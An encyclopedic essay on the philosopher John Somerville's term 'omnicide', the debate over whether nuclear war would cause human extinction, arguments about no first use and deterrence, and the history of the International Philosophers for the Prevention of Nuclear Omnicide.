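# John Somerville's "omnicide" and the International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide

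## John Somerville and the meaning of "omnicide"

John Somerville (1905–1994) was an American philosopher who spent the first half of his career explaining Soviet thought to Americans and much of the second half campaigning against nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear war would leave nobody alive, and so would not be a war in any earlier sense of the word. He called it "omnicide", the killing of everyone. In 1983 he co-founded the International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide (IPPNO), which brought together philosophers from both sides of the Cold War. General dictionaries now list the word, and later writers have applied it to other ways humans might cause their own extinction.

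### From Soviet philosophy to nuclear weapons

Somerville grew up in Manhattan and took all his degrees at Columbia University. From 1935 to 1937 he and his wife, Rose Maurer Somerville, lived in the Soviet Union, where he studied Soviet philosophy. He received his doctorate in 1938 and published *Soviet Philosophy: A Study of Theory and Practice* in 1946. His papers are now at the Hoover Institution, an archive and research centre at Stanford. The catalogue, Siekierski's *Register of the John Somerville papers* (2010), lists diaries from his years in the Soviet Union and interviews with professors in Moscow.

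Somerville's *The Philosophy of Peace* came out in 1949, as the Cold War was intensifying. Albert Einstein, a friend, wrote in its introduction that the book showed "remarkable independence and courage" and might counteract the "hysterical fear" of the time. *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times profile, quotes the passage and is the fullest record of how Somerville explained "omnicide" to a general audience.

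In the 1950s Somerville testified at three trials as an expert witness on Marxism-Leninism. The US government was then prosecuting Communist Party members for advocating its violent overthrow, so juries had to decide what Marxist texts meant. He wrote about the cases in *The Communist Trials and the American Tradition* (1956). During the next decade he worked to connect American and Soviet philosophers. In 1962 he founded *Soviet Studies in Philosophy*, a quarterly of translations that he edited until 1987. In 1963 he helped to organise a conference of American and Soviet philosophers in Mexico City, the first of its kind, and then a public dialogue in Washington.

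Somerville said that about a year after Hiroshima, he read the findings on the damage and understood what atomic weapons might become. But nuclear weapons became the main subject of his recorded work only in the 1970s, after he had moved to California. He published *The Peace Revolution* in 1975 and a play about the Cuban missile crisis, *The Crisis*, in 1976. In 1978 he co-founded the Union of American and Japanese Professionals Against Nuclear Omnicide and served as its American president. Little has been published about the union, though Siekierski lists its pamphlets and a file of correspondence from 1982 to 1989 in the archive. The union's name bears on when Somerville began to use the word "omnicide".

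Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. First use means firing a nuclear weapon before the opponent has fired one. The United States and its NATO allies kept that option open in case they were losing a conventional war in Europe, and Somerville campaigned for a pledge of no first use. In a limited nuclear war, the two sides restrict the number of weapons or the choice of targets. The British historian E. P. Thompson (1980) explained in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* why planners had become interested in limited nuclear war. Intercontinental missiles were so destructive that they did deter attacks, which left the armed forces with immense resources they could never use. The accurate cruise missiles that NATO decided in December 1979 to station in Europe made a smaller war look feasible.

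### Why "war" seemed the wrong word

Somerville objected to what people assume when they use the word "war". He told the Los Angeles Times that however destructive past wars were, most of the human race could count on surviving them, and the planet would still be fit to live on. On that assumption, it made sense to ask who would win, and even whether a war was just. He thought that armies resisting Hitler had fought a just one. If nobody would survive a nuclear conflict, these questions lose their point, but calling it a "war" still leads people to ask them.

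He made the same case to philosophers in "Nuclear War is Omnicide", a chapter in a 1985 anthology edited by Michael Allen Fox and Leo Groarke. The Polish reviewer Borgosz summarised his argument sympathetically in *Etyka i wojna jądrowa* ("Ethics and Nuclear War"). Somerville argued that people imagine nuclear war as a worse version of earlier wars, in which more people would die but the species would survive and go on developing. In his view, the term "third world war" expresses this mistake because it places nuclear war in a series with the first two. Unlike earlier wars, a nuclear war could not continue policy by armed means, because no policy could outlast it.

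Schell (1982) also distrusted the vocabulary of nuclear war, but he kept the old words, whereas Somerville wanted a replacement. On the first page of *The Fate of the Earth*, his bestseller about nuclear extinction, Schell put both "weapons" and "war" in quotation marks to mark them as inadequate, and wrote that the significance of the bombs went far beyond war. He put the number of warheads at the time at about fifty thousand, with about 1.6 million times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

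### How much has to die

Explanations of Somerville's word differ in scope. Siekierski defines omnicide as the extinction of the human species by human action. William Gay's *A History of Concerned Philosophers For Peace* (2003) describes the prospect as the extinction of "all sentient life". Gay, a philosopher, was for many years the newsletter editor of that North American association, which was for a time affiliated with IPPNO. The Los Angeles Times profile gives the widest definition, the killing of all life and the "destruction of all things", though a few lines earlier the reporter describes Somerville as looking for a word for the killing of all humans.

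All three are other people's summaries, and people often blur the killing of all humans with the destruction of all life. In *Preventing Omnicide* (2009), David Krieger of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, defines the word as the destruction of all life and, within a few sentences, calls it the genocide of humanity writ large.

The choice of meaning greatly affects what someone who says "nuclear war is omnicide" has to show. On the human reading, they only have to show that no group of people anywhere would survive the blast, fallout and hunger and have descendants, which is already a strong claim. On Gay's reading, rats, seabirds and deep-ocean fish must die as well. If "all life" is meant literally, so must bacteria that live in rock far below the surface, which no arsenal could reach. "All things" can only be rhetoric, because the rock would still be there.

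If omnicide is the killing of all sentient life, animals are also victims in their own right, and if it is the killing of all life, so are forests. These wider readings can exclude cases that the human reading includes. A disease engineered to kill every human being and nothing else would be omnicide under Siekierski's definition but not Gay's. Somerville's reason for rejecting the word "war" concerns human survivors, so it requires only the human reading, which is also the easiest to defend.

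### Genocide, suicide and exterminism

The obvious model for the word was "genocide", which the Polish-Jewish scholar Raphael Lemkin coined in 1944 in response to the Holocaust. The United Nations' 1948 definition, which Dictionary.com's *genocide* quotes, covers murder and other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Omnicide differs on nearly every point. It kills everyone rather than a particular group, and destroying a part is not enough. The dead include the killers and everyone who might have tried them or remembered the victims. Genocide requires intent, both in the UN definition and in the legal sense in Merriam-Webster's *Genocide*, but it is less clear whether omnicide does.

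Krieger also calls omnicide "suicide for all". The phrase conveys that the human species would be destroying itself, but it misdescribes almost everyone involved, because a handful of officials would choose nuclear war and billions of people who had not agreed to it would be killed. The older expression "race suicide" does describe a voluntary ending. Scheetz's *Onomasticon II*, a hobbyist's list of English words in "-cide", explains it as the gradual extinction of a race whose members choose to have too few children. If all of humanity did that, the species would become extinct through human choices without anyone being killed. Siekierski's phrase "as a result of human action" might count this as omnicide, but it seems right to exclude it because the suffix "-cide" comes from the Latin *caedere*, to cut or kill.

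Thompson's "exterminism", which readers can easily confuse with omnicide, refers to a process that was already under way in 1980. Thompson noticed that the two arsenals had kept growing, from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, long after each side had enough to deter the other. He did not think that any government's aims explained this. Laboratories wanted to test improvements, the armed services competed for budgets, arms firms wanted contracts, and each bloc used the other's new weapons to justify its own. Together, these pressures produced a thrust towards extermination for which no single person was responsible. Thompson took from the socialist writer Peter Sedgwick the idea that a third world war might break out as "something that no one willed".

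Exterminism is therefore a condition of societies, whereas omnicide is an event. Two superpowers could live under exterminism for decades without committing omnicide, and a small group with an engineered disease could commit omnicide in a world without any arms race. The difference also affects where people look for a remedy. "Omnicide" sounds like the name of a crime, which draws attention to the people who would commit it and their decision to do so. Thompson thought this emphasis misleading, because by the time anyone had to decide, the missiles might be ten minutes away and the choice in the hands of military technicians. Somerville knew of Thompson's work, or at least collected it, since his papers include a file of Thompson's writings and clippings that starts in 1981.

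### Three cases

If an asteroid killed everyone, that would be extinction but not omnicide, because no human being did the killing. In looser usage the two words are now synonyms, which removes the one thing that "omnicide" adds, human agency. The case is harder if governments saw the asteroid coming and could have deflected it, but argued over the cost until it was too late. Siekierski's definition refers to action and doesn't mention failures to act. In ordinary usage, people would probably call this catastrophic negligence and reserve "-cide" for those who cause the danger.

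A nuclear war that left one million survivors, roughly one in every five thousand people alive when Somerville gave his interview, would not be omnicide on the strict definition. Some later writers use a looser one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) counts events that kill "all or almost all" humans, which would presumably include this war. Somerville might have denied that the survivors could last long, since he expected whatever part of the world did not die quickly to die slowly. The war would meet the strict definition only if the survivors later died out from its effects.

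Somerville said that most of humanity survives a war and that nobody survives omnicide, so a conflict that killed 60 per cent of the world's people, or all but a million of them, would be neither. His argument that "war" is an inadequate word therefore does not establish that "omnicide" is the right one. Borgosz reports that Groarke, in his reply to Somerville's chapter, accepted "omnicide" for a global nuclear war but not for a limited one. Whether a limited war could stay limited depends on how governments and commanders would behave, which a definition cannot settle.

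The last case is an accidental launch, in which a warning system fails, an officer launches in response to the false alarm, the other side retaliates, and everyone dies. Some definitions of omnicide would exclude this case because nobody intended the outcome. The dictionary entry *omnicide* in A Way with Words consists of a 2006 quotation from the writer Lauren Moret, who uses the word to mean a "deliberately induced" end to history and culture. The parallel with genocide, which requires intent, also suggests excluding accidents.

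The parallel with homicide is the better guide, and it supports the opposite conclusion, that omnicide need not be intended. A driver who kills a pedestrian through carelessness has committed a homicide, whatever the court decides about guilt. Siekierski's definition likewise requires only human action. If omnicide required the aim of killing everyone, the word would also exclude the dangers that Somerville was campaigning about. Hardly any government has an interest in exterminating its own population along with the enemy's, but a leader might well order a launch while foreseeing the result or refusing to think about it, and a machine or a sergeant might start the sequence by mistake. Critch and Tsimerman also allow for omnicides for which no one is primarily responsible. Intent still matters a great deal to how much blame anyone deserves, as it does with the driver.

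### Who coined the word

Gay writes that Somerville coined "omnicide" in 1979. Siekierski and Krieger also say he coined the word, and the Los Angeles Times reporter wrote more cautiously that he "is given credit" for it. These four sources are probably not independent, since one is an interview with Somerville, one is a guide to his papers, and the other two come from the peace movement, in which he was well known.

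The date of 1979 is almost certainly too late. Gay cites no text for it, and Siekierski's chronology dates the start of the American and Japanese union, which had "Nuclear Omnicide" in its name, to 1978. The archive also holds a folder of writings "relating to Japan and nuclear omnicide" dated 1973–1979, but an archivist may have chosen the label, and the earliest papers inside need not contain the word. Somerville was evidently using it by 1978 and may have begun some years earlier.

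Somerville was not the first to use the word, either. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *omnicide* to 1959, with the same meaning it has today, and Dictionary.com dates it to 1955–60. Both dates may well come from a single printed example. Neither entry names its author, though the British theatre critic Kenneth Tynan is a possible candidate. Even one example from 1959 shows that the word existed nearly twenty years before Somerville's union did.

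He could still have invented the word independently. Anyone who knows "genocide" and a little Latin can put "omni-" in front of "-cide", and the profile describes him searching for a term that would go beyond suicide and genocide. The word was also rare enough for him to have missed it. Scheetz searched several reverse and rhyming dictionaries, as well as large general ones, for a list whose latest dated item is from an October 1978 magazine. The list includes "ecocide", "terracide" and even "Georgicide", the killing of someone named George, but not "omnicide". This evidence does not rule out that Somerville had come across the word and forgotten it.

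His claim to have popularised the word is much stronger. He put it into the names of two organisations and the title of a philosophical chapter, and the editors at Merriam-Webster chose a sentence of his to illustrate it. But its reach in his lifetime was modest. In 1986, the year of the profile, the disarmament campaigner Harold Willens asked a columnist at the same newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, to help him name the threat from runaway nuclear technology. *Naming the nightmare*, the resulting column, considered Willens's own suggestion, "technophilia", and offered "bombfix". Neither man mentioned "omnicide", though it would not quite have suited Willens, who wanted a name for a predicament rather than for a killing.

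## Somerville's argument against nuclear war and the objections to it

Somerville based his moral argument on the belief that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He concluded that the United States should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and should give them up even if the Soviet Union kept its own. The promise is much easier to defend than the disarmament. Much of the peace movement took for granted that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but Brian Martin, an Australian physicist and peace activist, attacked this claim in 1982.

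### The argument in steps

Somerville made his case to the Los Angeles Times in passing remarks. In order, they run roughly as follows:

1. A general nuclear war would kill everyone.
2. Nobody can keep a nuclear war limited, because the other side would have to cooperate.
3. A war can be just only if people survive to enjoy what it defends.
4. So no use of nuclear weapons can be justified.

The numbering of the steps and the wording of step 3 are reconstructions. Step 3 rests on Somerville's contrast between the just fight against Hitler and a war that destroys all humankind. Presumably he meant that the defeat of Hitler left people alive to benefit from it. He did not state step 4 explicitly either, though he wanted society to brand nuclear weapons intolerable.

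Without step 2, the argument would condemn only an all-out exchange, and some nuclear weapons have much narrower uses. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), thought a few of these uses could be legitimate. He argued that the traditional rules of just war do not in themselves forbid intercepting a ballistic missile or using a nuclear depth charge against a submarine. Somerville would have had to answer that more weapons would be fired after the depth charge. He said the Soviets laughed at American talk of limits and asked whether the Americans would hold back if the Soviets had struck first.

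### From no first use to unilateral disarmament

A policy of no first use follows fairly directly from Somerville's argument, because if starting a nuclear exchange leads to everyone's death, no government has a good reason to start one. Somerville liked a story about a Soviet delegate who told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that each country could wipe out the other, so the only sane thing was for neither to start. Both countries could follow that advice without giving up any weapons.

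Somerville chaired the National Campaign for No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons. An effort in 1980 left few published traces, but he described his spring 1984 petition drive in the interview. Eighteen members of Congress signed, along with many scientists he had recruited. President Reagan refused. According to Somerville, the only source for the wording, the White House replied, "We cannot give up the option of first use of nuclear weapons." He added that in a poll soon afterwards, 81 per cent of people thought Reagan's policy was already no first use. He blamed this on Reagan's statement that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

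Reagan could have believed that statement and still refused the pledge, because NATO relied on the threat of first use. A letter to The New York Review of Books, answering an article of July 1982, explained that the pledge would require NATO to abandon its plan to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons against an attack that its conventional forces could not stop. The letter welcomed this, but acknowledged the problem of what to do if those forces really were inferior. Somerville could reply that a nuclear defence would not save Europe. He expected the fire and radiation from an American strike on the Soviet Union to all but eliminate America's friends in Europe and Britain.

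The argument for unilateral disarmament needs more premises, because a government could decide never to fire its missiles and still keep them, since they might deter an opponent who cannot be sure of that decision. To show that it should give them up, Somerville had to establish that disarming would make nuclear war less likely, or at least less deadly, and that this benefit would outweigh whatever else the country might lose, including its independence. He argued that if either side ever used a nuclear weapon, it would wipe out the world or change it irreparably, so a country's own missiles could not protect it.

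### Preventive eschatology and the Cuban missile crisis

Somerville called the philosophy of peace "a kind of preventive eschatology". Eschatology is the branch of theology that deals with last things, such as death, judgement and the end of the world, and Somerville explained it as the study of the end of all things. In most religious traditions the end will come whatever people do, and the believer's task is to prepare for it. Somerville was writing about an end that people would bring on themselves and could therefore prevent.

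The phrase resembles "preventive medicine", but doctors can study patients who have died of a disease, whereas nobody would survive an omnicide to study it. Anyone trying to prevent one therefore has to work from calculations and near misses. The closest one Somerville knew of was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from the island.

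Somerville wrote about the Cuban missile crisis at least twice. *The Crisis* (Somerville, 1976) is a documentary play subtitled "The True Story About How the World Almost Ended", which he published himself in San Diego as a 62-page pamphlet. Paul Allen, a philosophy professor who taught the play in Pennsylvania, said it was about how President Kennedy "took us over the brink". In the subtitle of *War, omnicide and sanity*, Somerville (1989) promised to draw "the lesson" of the crisis.

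A defender of deterrence can draw the opposite lesson from the same events and argue that fear of retaliation made both leaders step back. The peaceful outcome does not settle which reading is right, because peace was still the more likely result if the chance of war in October 1962 was one in three, and because no one would have survived an omnicide to debate the question.

### "A dozen times over"

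Somerville said that the superpowers could kill every man, woman and child "a dozen times over". He did not show the calculation, but he mentioned figures that could have gone into it. A bomb measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) had killed 125,000 people outright in Hiroshima. The superpowers now had 50,000 large weapons, measured in megatons (millions of tons), and there were four to five billion people on earth.

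Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, had already criticized a calculation of this kind with almost the same answer. If the 13-kiloton Hiroshima bomb killed 130,000 people, it killed ten for every tonne of explosive power. At that rate, 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, over 12 times the world's population at the time.

Part of the mistake is about physics. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, and the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power 2/3. A one-megaton bomb has about 67 times the yield of a 15-kiloton bomb, but its blast destroys only about 16 times the area, though fires can spread the damage further. If all the weapons were that large, the correction would reduce "a dozen times" to about three times, which would still be more than enough.

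The larger mistake is to assume that every bomb would fall on another city like Hiroshima. Martin imagined a bomb a thousand times as powerful falling on Hiroshima itself. It could not have killed 130 million people, because only about 250,000 were there. At that ratio of deaths to explosive power, the same 6,500 megatons would kill less than one twenty-fifth of humanity. This is not a forecast either, since nobody would aim so large a bomb at so small a city. Martin's point was that explosive power per person is a poor guide to how many people would die.

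The weapons were also smaller than Somerville implied. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, put the two arsenals' combined yield at about 11,000 megatons. Across 50,000 weapons, that averages about a fifth of a megaton each. Lackey (1987), in *Out on a Nuclear Limb*, a review of the anthology that included Somerville's chapter, noted that American megatonnage had fallen by 75 per cent since about 1960. The planners wanted to destroy particular targets, and accuracy mattered more for that than explosive force.

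### Martin's case against extinction

Martin estimated that a war using most of the world's nuclear bombs, with cities among the targets, would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more, though he thought this very uncertain. He expected some four billion people to survive, many of them in Latin America, Africa and South Asia.

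He did not think fallout would reach the survivors in lethal amounts. The most dangerous fallout comes down within days, downwind of explosions near the ground, and the rest loses most of its radioactivity by the time it has travelled round the world. The remaining radioactivity might still cause cancers and genetic defects in tens of millions of people over several decades.

Schell based his case for extinction mainly on the loss of ozone. The fireball of a bomb larger than about a megaton rises 10 to 15 kilometres and carries nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that absorbs ultraviolet light. Studies in the mid-1970s had found that 10,000 megatons could halve the ozone over the northern hemisphere for several years. But both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with more numerous, smaller ones, which put little nitrogen oxide that high. Martin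 also doubted Schell's prediction of widespread blindness. At the equator, sunlight passes through only about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, and blindness is not known to be more common there as a result.

Martin belonged to the peace movement and thought the belief in extinction was damaging it. People who expect everyone to die may see no point in acting, and they have no reason to plan for the aftermath. He expected even a limited nuclear war to bring states of emergency, mass arrests of dissidents and a faster arms race, and thought activists were unprepared for this. The belief also encouraged activists to appeal to national leaders, since there seemed to be no time for slower social change.

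Martin's evidence for these effects was thin. He cited experiments on subjects such as smoking, in which milder warnings sometimes changed behaviour more than strong ones did, and he accepted that fear of extinction moved some people to act. Somerville had noticed the same resignation, and told the Los Angeles Times that talk of omnicide numbed people and that fear of it fed apathy. But he thought people should discipline themselves to face the prospect, whereas Martin thought the prospect was exaggerated and that several hundred million deaths were reason enough to act.

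### Nuclear winter

Martin's 1982 article mentioned new research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could darken the northern hemisphere for months. Late in 1983, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan developed the idea into the theory of "nuclear winter". Rain can't wash out soot that reaches the stratosphere, so the soot can block sunlight for years, and crops may fail in countries that were not bombed. Partridge (1986), in *Nuclear Doctrine, Rationality and the Moral Point of View*, quotes Sagan telling a television audience that biologists saw "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species".

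This research was a better basis for Somerville's first premise than the calculation about killing everyone a dozen times, but his chapter in the 1985 anthology did not use it. Borgosz complained in *Etyka i wojna jądrowa* that nobody could convincingly prove nuclear war to be omnicide without it, though he allowed that the anthology's essays might have been written too early to include it. He also objected that William Gay, in the same anthology, had listed the belief that nobody could survive a nuclear war among the public's myths.

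In a later article, Martin accepted that nuclear winter might kill up to several hundred million more people, but he did not expect serious effects near the equator, for example in India. He also complained that nobody had studied how people might adapt, by moving to milder coasts or by eating grain instead of feeding it to cattle. Lackey was willing to suppose that two billion people would die, but added that "this is still not omnicide".

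Martin's estimate now looks low. An opinion article on Common Dreams, an American news site, reports that nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, according to recent research. The fullest recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned. Its committee found that many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles could supply. The review's own four scenarios involve one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads.

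The committee traced how an explosion might lead to famine and found serious gaps at every stage. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and a blast can put out fires as well as start them. Researchers do not know how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere, and they cannot predict how governments and food markets would respond. These uncertainties accumulate from one stage to the next. The committee expects smoke as well as nitrogen oxides to deplete ozone, which counts against Martin's confidence about ozone.

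The National Academies committee ran no models of its own, and fallout was outside its remit, so its report neither confirms nor rules out extinction. It recommended that American agencies support projects to compare the existing models. Ross (2025) wrote in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article in an arms control magazine, that scientists were divided. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

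Somerville presented extinction as a certainty, which the evidence does not support. Extinction is better treated as a possibility that nobody has been able to exclude, especially for a war fought with the arsenals of the 1980s. Some present-day critics of nuclear weapons are more careful. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, for example, Rohlfing (2023) says only that the weapons have the potential to cause "catastrophic, or even existential, harm".

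### If billions die but not everyone

If a nuclear war killed three billion people and the rest eventually recovered, Somerville's argument would fail as it stands, because people would be left to enjoy whatever the war had defended. But the war would still be unjust. The traditional rules of just war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and harm out of proportion to the good a war achieves. If the nuclear winter hypothesis is even roughly right, many of the dead would be in countries that had no part in the war, and no government could plausibly claim that its own independence was worth their lives.

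Replacing survival with proportionality makes the argument stronger, because it no longer depends on the factual claim that is hardest to establish. It also removes a difficulty in step 3. If an aggressor were certain to kill everyone on earth whether or not anyone fought back, resistance would surely be just, though nobody would survive to benefit from it. Somerville's nuclear war is wrong because the people fighting it would cause the deaths, and this would be equally true if they killed three billion people rather than everyone.

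But proportionality involves comparing harms, so it cannot rule out every nuclear weapon in advance. Kenny's depth charge, for example, might kill a hundred sailors and save a city. To condemn its use, Somerville would still need his claim that nobody can keep a nuclear war limited.

### Whether a nuclear war could stay limited

This claim had good evidence behind it in the 1980s. The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985), quotes the Australian strategist Desmond Ball on Soviet military doctrine. Ball found that once anyone had used a nuclear weapon, Soviet forces were expected to win the war quickly through massive strikes, and that their habits left little room for restraint on American terms. Shue thought this combined tragically with NATO's policy of first use, because a few NATO weapons could provoke an overwhelming Soviet attack.

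This makes escalation likely, but not certain. Martin pointed out that a nuclear war might be confined to the Middle East or to remote military bases. Somerville's view of governments also gives some reason to expect restraint. He trusted none of them, but he thought Americans should believe Mikhail Gorbachev's offer to abolish nuclear weapons, because it was in the Soviet Union's interest not to be annihilated. A Soviet leader would still have that interest after the first explosion, and might well look for a way to stop if he could still communicate with Washington and control his own forces.

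The case against first use does not require certainty that it would escalate, because even a one-in-three chance of billions of deaths would be reason enough not to fire a battlefield nuclear weapon.

### Deterrence and disarming alone

Kenny distinguished two groups who rejected full-scale nuclear war but still defended deterrence. The first thought that some uses of nuclear weapons could be legitimate. The second thought that every use would be wrong, but wanted to keep the weapons to deter the enemy. Somerville's argument, if it works, refutes the first group's position, but the second group can accept all four of his steps.

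Somerville replied that any use of nuclear weapons by anyone would ruin the world. But the United States used two in 1945 and the world survived. Japan could not retaliate in kind, and neither could the United States if it had disarmed alone. Shue asks in a note whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki might show that nuclear attacks break the morale of a country without nuclear weapons. A defender of deterrence would worry less about omnicide than about the United States surrendering after one or two of its cities were destroyed, or merely threatened. The danger of escalation does not support Somerville's reply, because two sides cannot exchange nuclear strikes if only one of them has the weapons. The story about Harriman has the same weakness. Neither side could sanely start a nuclear war because each could wipe out the other, which would no longer be true after one side had disarmed.

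Nuclear winter gave Somerville a better reply. Partridge quotes Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, who argued that if the findings were correct, a major nuclear attack would be suicide for the attacker even if the victim was unarmed. Fear of the effect on the climate would then deter a major attack, but not a small one, which would produce too little smoke to harm the attacker.

Whether disarming alone would have been wise therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one war in 50 years is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Somerville could argue that disarmament would lower the yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, while a defender of deterrence could argue that it would raise the risk by the same amount by tempting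 the Soviet Union to attack. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that people's views on nuclear weapons tend to depend on whether they fear nuclear war or the Soviets more.

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman argued that a third world war was inevitable if people kept to their old ways of thinking. War is inevitable if the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, but not if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the chance of a war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. Gradual improvements, such as no first use, better communication and smaller arsenals, could therefore prevent a war without either side disarming alone.

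The size of the war matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose that deterrence keeps the yearly risk of war at 0.1 per cent, but that a war would kill two billion people. Suppose also that disarming alone raises the yearly risk to 1 per cent, but that a one-sided attack would kill ten million. Over 50 years, the expected number of deaths is about 98 million with deterrence and 4 million without it. On these invented figures, disarmament saves lives even though it makes an attack more likely. This reasoning does not depend on believing in omnicide, and Lackey, who did not believe in it, had published a moral case for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1984. It leaves out the harm of living under a power that can threaten without being threatened in return, and Somerville said little about that.

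## How IPPNO was founded, what it did and how it changed

IPPNO grew out of meetings between American and Soviet philosophers that Somerville had helped arrange since 1963. Its founders wanted to make these occasional meetings permanent, so that philosophers could regularly discuss how to keep the peace while continuing to disagree about capitalism and communism. The group held international meetings in 1986, 1988 and 1990. When the Cold War ended, it had to look for another purpose.

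### Dialogue before IPPNO

The first of these meetings took place in Mexico City during the Thirteenth International Congress of Philosophy. Siekierski dates it to August 1963, but the congress ran from 7 to 14 September. The meeting was not on the programme, and the participants agreed on its form after the congress had begun. They talked for about two and a half hours, and only Americans and Soviets took part. Somerville chaired it with Howard Parsons, another American philosopher. Both had led the small society that organised it, which studied dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. In a front-page headline, the newspaper *Excélsior* called the meeting secret and summed up its conclusion as a struggle with ideas, never with weapons. An American journal published an account, *The American-Soviet Philosophic Conference in Mexico* (1964).

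The main congress was less friendly. Fourteen of the roughly 800 participants were Soviet philosophers, and Panizo described their part in it in *The XIII International Congress of Philosophy*. One of them, Konstantinov, argued that the best thing philosophers could do for mankind was to prevent war. The head of the delegation, Fedoseyev, said that communists were the most consistent humanists and that capitalism could not let individuals develop fully. The delegation handed out a thousand copies of its papers. Some of the other delegates complained of indoctrination. Others thought it hypocritical of the Soviets to praise human freedom while admitting that they could not walk around Mexico City without another Soviet beside them. Panizo, a Dominican priest from a university in the Philippines, was hardly neutral, since he saw the congress as a contest between materialism and belief in the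 spirit.

On 27 December 1963 Somerville brought American and Soviet philosophers together again, at a conference of the American Philosophical Association in Washington. A later colloquium, at the Fifteenth World Congress of Philosophy in Varna, Bulgaria, in 1973, was about nuclear weapons. Its proceedings appeared in 1981 as Somerville's *Soviet Marxism and Nuclear War*. According to the publisher's description, specialists in Marxism from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, East Germany, Japan and the United States, debated Soviet policies and attitudes towards using nuclear weapons.

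Marxists had a particular reason to argue about this, because Lenin had adopted the Prussian general Clausewitz's view that war continues politics by other means. Somerville denied that this could be true of a war that killed everyone. A Marxist could give up Lenin's view in the case of nuclear war, keep it only as an account of how wars begin, or deny that a nuclear war would kill everyone. The publisher lists the speakers' countries but not the positions they took.

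### Montreal, August 1983

At the Seventeenth World Congress in Montreal, some forty philosophers from ten countries took part in three sessions on philosophy, cultural cooperation and world peace, according to a notice in *Announcements/Chronique*, the news column of the Canadian philosophy journal *Dialogue*. The organisers divided the time equally between Marxist and non-Marxist speakers. An open meeting then decided to form a lasting association and approved its constitution on 23 August.

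Under the constitution, IPPNO consisted of national sections, and any country could form one. The presidents of the sections elected an international president, who served for two years and committed to organising a conference in his or her own country. In principle this would move the leadership from country to country, so that neither superpower could keep it. Somerville became the first president and agreed to hold the first conference in the United States in 1985 or 1986.

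The rule about speaking time balanced doctrines rather than countries, so an American Marxist would have spoken on the Marxist side with the Soviets. But a Soviet philosopher who had come to doubt Marxism could hardly have asked for non-Marxist time if he wanted to keep working in Moscow.

### The philosophers and the physicians

IPPNO's name closely follows that of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980. Somerville almost certainly had that name in mind, since his papers include a file on Bernard Lown, the American cardiologist who co-founded IPPNW. He changed "Physicians" to "Philosophers" and, as his argument required, "War" to "Omnicide".

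Umaña (2025), speaking as a member of IPPNW, described its original mission as preventing what doctors cannot treat. The group based its principles on medical findings, which it set out in *The Moscow Declaration* (1987). A single one-megaton explosion over a major city would kill nearly a million people and leave hundreds of thousands burned or wounded, and medicine could do little for them. American and Soviet doctors could agree on this without discussing Marxism. Philosophers lacked this advantage because they had no comparable findings, and they had come partly to discuss the disagreement between their two schools.

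IPPNW could also build on national medical organisations. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 and by 2010 had member organisations in 62 countries, according to the directory entry *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW)*. It is still active, and Common Dreams' *From Nagasaki, a Prescription for Survival* (2025) reports that 324 people attended its congress in Nagasaki in October 2025. IPPNO was always much smaller and depended heavily on Somerville.

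### The conferences

IPPNO held its first conference in St. Louis in 1986. It described the main purpose as dialogue among countries with "differing ideologies and social systems" in its call for papers, printed in Dialogue. It planned five days of open sessions and promised an organising committee representing all major countries and all philosophical viewpoints. Scholars from any discipline related to preventing nuclear conflict could offer a paper of up to twenty minutes. Siekierski's entry for the conference mentions Linus Pauling, the American chemist who had won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace.

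In 1988 IPPNO held two symposium sessions, on 21 and 24 August, at the Eighteenth World Congress in Brighton, England, rather than a separate conference. The topic, according to the call for papers in *Announcements/Chronique*, was "What Must We Do to Prevent Nuclear Omnicide?", under the general heading of the philosophy of peace in the nuclear age. The 1990 conference was in Moscow. Siekierski lists programmes, reports and minutes from these meetings but no published proceedings, so anyone who wants the speeches or resolutions has to search the boxes at the Hoover Institution.

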